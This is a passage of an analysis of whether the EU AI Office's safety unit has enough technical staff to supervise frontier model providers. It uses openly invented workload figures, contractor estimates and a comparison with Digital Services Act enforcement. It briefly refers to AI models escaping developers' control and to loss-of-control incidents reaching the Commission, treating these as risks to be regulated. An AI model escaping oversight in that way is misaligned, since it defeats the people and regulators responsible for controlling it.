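Eight think tanks and dozens of experts later signed an open letter demanding 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). This short article on a Czech website does not name the think tanks or explain how they arrived at the number. It compares the 160 with a current team of 36. Reaching 160 from there in about four years would take a net gain of roughly 31 people a year. If the 160 covers both units, which already have 72 people, the gain would be 22 a year, and the 38 posts would provide more than a third of the total increase.

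AI Founders also advised Czech companies that enforcement would depend on complaints for now, and would become systematic once the team reached half of the 160, or 80. That is only eight more than the two units have today, so a company that planned its compliance around the figure of 36 could face systematic enforcement sooner than it expects.

In July 2026, researchers and civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". According to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia whose director also signed, the signatories included Stuart Russell, several members of the European Parliament, and Yoshua Bengio, who had helped write the code's safety chapter. Touzet, whose organisation was among those behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for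 years. She wanted the message on record before the first decisions so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after the fact.

Voss had also changed his emphasis by the autumn. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), he said that the Commission's working methods didn't suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Hiring more staff would not by itself fix a slow procedure. The same newsletter summarises a *New York Times* article, based on more than 20 interviews, which reported that staffing and budget constraints were hampering enforcement and that the Office was still building up the technical knowledge it needed.

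### The argument that the Office is understaffed

Put in order, the critics' argument goes like this:

1. The Office has a large amount of technical work to do.
2. Much of that work needs the judgement of the Office's own staff.
3. The present staff can't supply that judgement for all the work.

Therefore, the Office needs more technologists.

The first premise is hard to dispute, especially since the Omnibus requires the Office to supervise many AI systems in addition to its work on models. The second is also sound, at least for choosing what to test and deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

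The third premise is the disputed one, and there is little direct evidence about it. The Office sent its first requests for information promptly and asked competent questions, but no compulsory evaluation is publicly known. The Office might lack the people to run one, or it might have had no reason to before reading the companies' answers.

### An example with 38 people

A rough calculation helps show where a shortage would appear first. The total is the size of the safety unit in July 2026, and all the other figures below are invented. The calculation assumes that each person works 200 days a year.

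| Group | People | Working days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Management, guidance and coordination | 8 | 1,600 |
| Contacts for individual providers | 8 | 1,600 |
| Engineers who build and run tests | 6 | 1,200 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear risks | 4 | 800 |
| Cyber offence | 4 | 800 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 800 |
| Harmful manipulation | 4 | 800 |

Suppose 15 providers each send two full reports a year, and each report takes a provider's contact 15 days and each of the four risk teams five days. The 30 reports would take the contacts 450 days in total and each risk team 150 days. The unit can manage that with well over half of everybody's time left for other work.

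Testing is much harder to fit in. If testing one model for one danger takes 200 days of the engineers' time, they can run six tests a year. Testing one model from each of 15 providers for four dangers would require 60 tests and take ten years, by which time the models would be long out of date.

Two formal cases would cause trouble sooner. If the Commission opened proceedings against two companies over escaped models, and each case took the loss-of-control team 300 days, the team would spend 750 of its 800 days on the cases and its share of the reports. It would have ten weeks of one person's time left for everything else, including the next incident. The manipulation team would still have 650 days free, so the average workload across the unit could look reasonable even though the four people the Commission needed most had little time left.

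Frequent releases make this worse. In autumn 2026 Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that rate, Google DeepMind would release about seven more models during a single three-month test. If each release came with a full report, Google alone would take up 20 of the loss-of-control team's 140 working days in those seven weeks, and seven providers releasing at the same rate would take up all 140.

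Many releases should need less work, because they are updates of an existing model or about as safe as an earlier one. But somebody has to check that the new version is similar, and the provider has an interest in saying it is.

The example suggests that 38 people could supervise by reviewing documents but could independently test only a few models. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If the engineers had reusable tools and finished each test in 50 days, they could run 24 a year, which would help the Office more than several extra provider contacts would.

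### Do only a few providers matter?

One reply, which Touzet made to Soares, is that the Office doesn't need to watch every provider equally. Because the Office has so few people, she wanted it to concentrate on the small number of providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred.

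In the example, concentrating on five providers would cut the combinations from 60 to 20, so the engineers could test each once in a little over three years. If they tested those providers for only the two most worrying dangers, they could finish in 20 months. This is a large improvement, and a regulator with limited staff should set priorities in a similar way.

But the Office needs the same range of skills whether it watches five providers or 50. A single frontier model can pose all four dangers, so in either case the Office needs a biologist, a security specialist and somebody who understands loss of control. It also can't completely ignore other developers. A developer just behind the frontier may have weaker safeguards than the leaders, and a small model distilled from a large one may never reach the compute threshold. The reply shows that the Office can do useful work with its present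 staff, and Touzet used it to make that point, not to argue that 35 people were enough.

### Can other people do the work?

Another reply is that most testing happens outside the Office, because providers do it themselves or pay for it, and the Commission has contractors and the Scientific Panel to help with the rest.

The contractors add a good deal of capacity. If the €9.08 million tender is spread over three years and a researcher costs €100,000 a year, it pays for about 30 people, nearly as many as the safety unit employs. The true number is lower because the contracts also have to cover software, cloud services and trials with human participants. If each of the panel's 60 members gave ten days a year, the panel would add the equivalent of only three full-time staff, though highly capable ones.

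So outsiders can supply much of the labour, which weakens the case for a figure such as 200. Outside labour doesn't help much with disputes, because a provider can't verify its own claims, and a contractor's result is only useful once an official has judged it correct. If every ten days of contractors' work needs one day of checking, 30 contractors would take up three of the Office's technologists full-time.

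SaferAI helped to organise the July letter and is also a partner in the consortium that the Commission pays to work on biological and chemical risks. It therefore has a stake in an Office that enforces actively and buys some outside expertise, though that doesn't make Touzet wrong about priorities.

### Is political will the tighter limit?

The strongest reply is that the Commission could already do more with its current staff if its leaders wanted to. According to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* article, von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide in September whether to step up regulation, because of the economic and geopolitical risks if other countries didn't follow. One of those risks is American pressure. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the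 EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price".

The same episode is evidence against the reply, since the Commission announced the fine despite the likely reaction, and it has also sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. It would probably have done neither if the commissioners were simply afraid of Washington.

People outside the Commission can't see whether cases are finished and waiting for a commissioner to act, which would suggest a lack of will, or still unfinished, which would suggest a lack of staff. A decision by January on whether to open proceedings against the two companies, as Bloomberg's sources expected, would be some evidence that leaders are willing, but a long silence would fit either explanation.

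The two limits, technical staff and political will, also affect each other. A commissioner who expects a fight with a foreign government will want a file without technical errors, and a thinly staffed team is more likely to produce one with gaps. The size of the team is also a political choice, which the Commission, the Council and Parliament make when they set the budget. If the real problem is political will, new staff might not be enough, but that doesn't refute the argument for hiring them.

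The main technical limit seems to be a shortage of skills in a few areas, particularly test engineering and loss of control, where incidents have already reached the Commission. Hiring ten well-chosen technologists could ease that shortage more than hiring 38 people in the usual mix of lawyers, case managers and engineers. The commissioners would still decide whether to open a case.

### The Digital Services Act team

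The team that Voss used as his model gives some idea of what difference a bigger staff would make. It works in the same department under the same commissioner and also supervises mostly American companies, so many of the political conditions are the same.

The European Commission's target of 200 people to enforce the Digital Services Act was for more than 20 very large platforms and search engines, or fewer than ten people for each. The two AI Office units have about five people for each of 15 model providers, and would have about seven with the extra posts. The gap in staff per platform or provider is therefore smaller than the gap in total staff, and it may be smaller still if the Commission's team fell short of its target.

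Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can charge the largest platforms an annual fee for supervising them, but the AI Act provides no such fee for model providers. A fee would make the AI Office less dependent on yearly budget negotiations. Each provider's share of 100 salaries would be negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of euros, but introducing the fee would require a change in the law.

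The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and, even with the extra staff, took two years to impose its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million. Part of that case concerned whether X's paid blue check marks misled users, which an official can examine by looking at the website. A case about whether a company tested its model properly will need more technical evidence, which will have to come from a team about a third the size of the one Virkkunen promised for the platforms.
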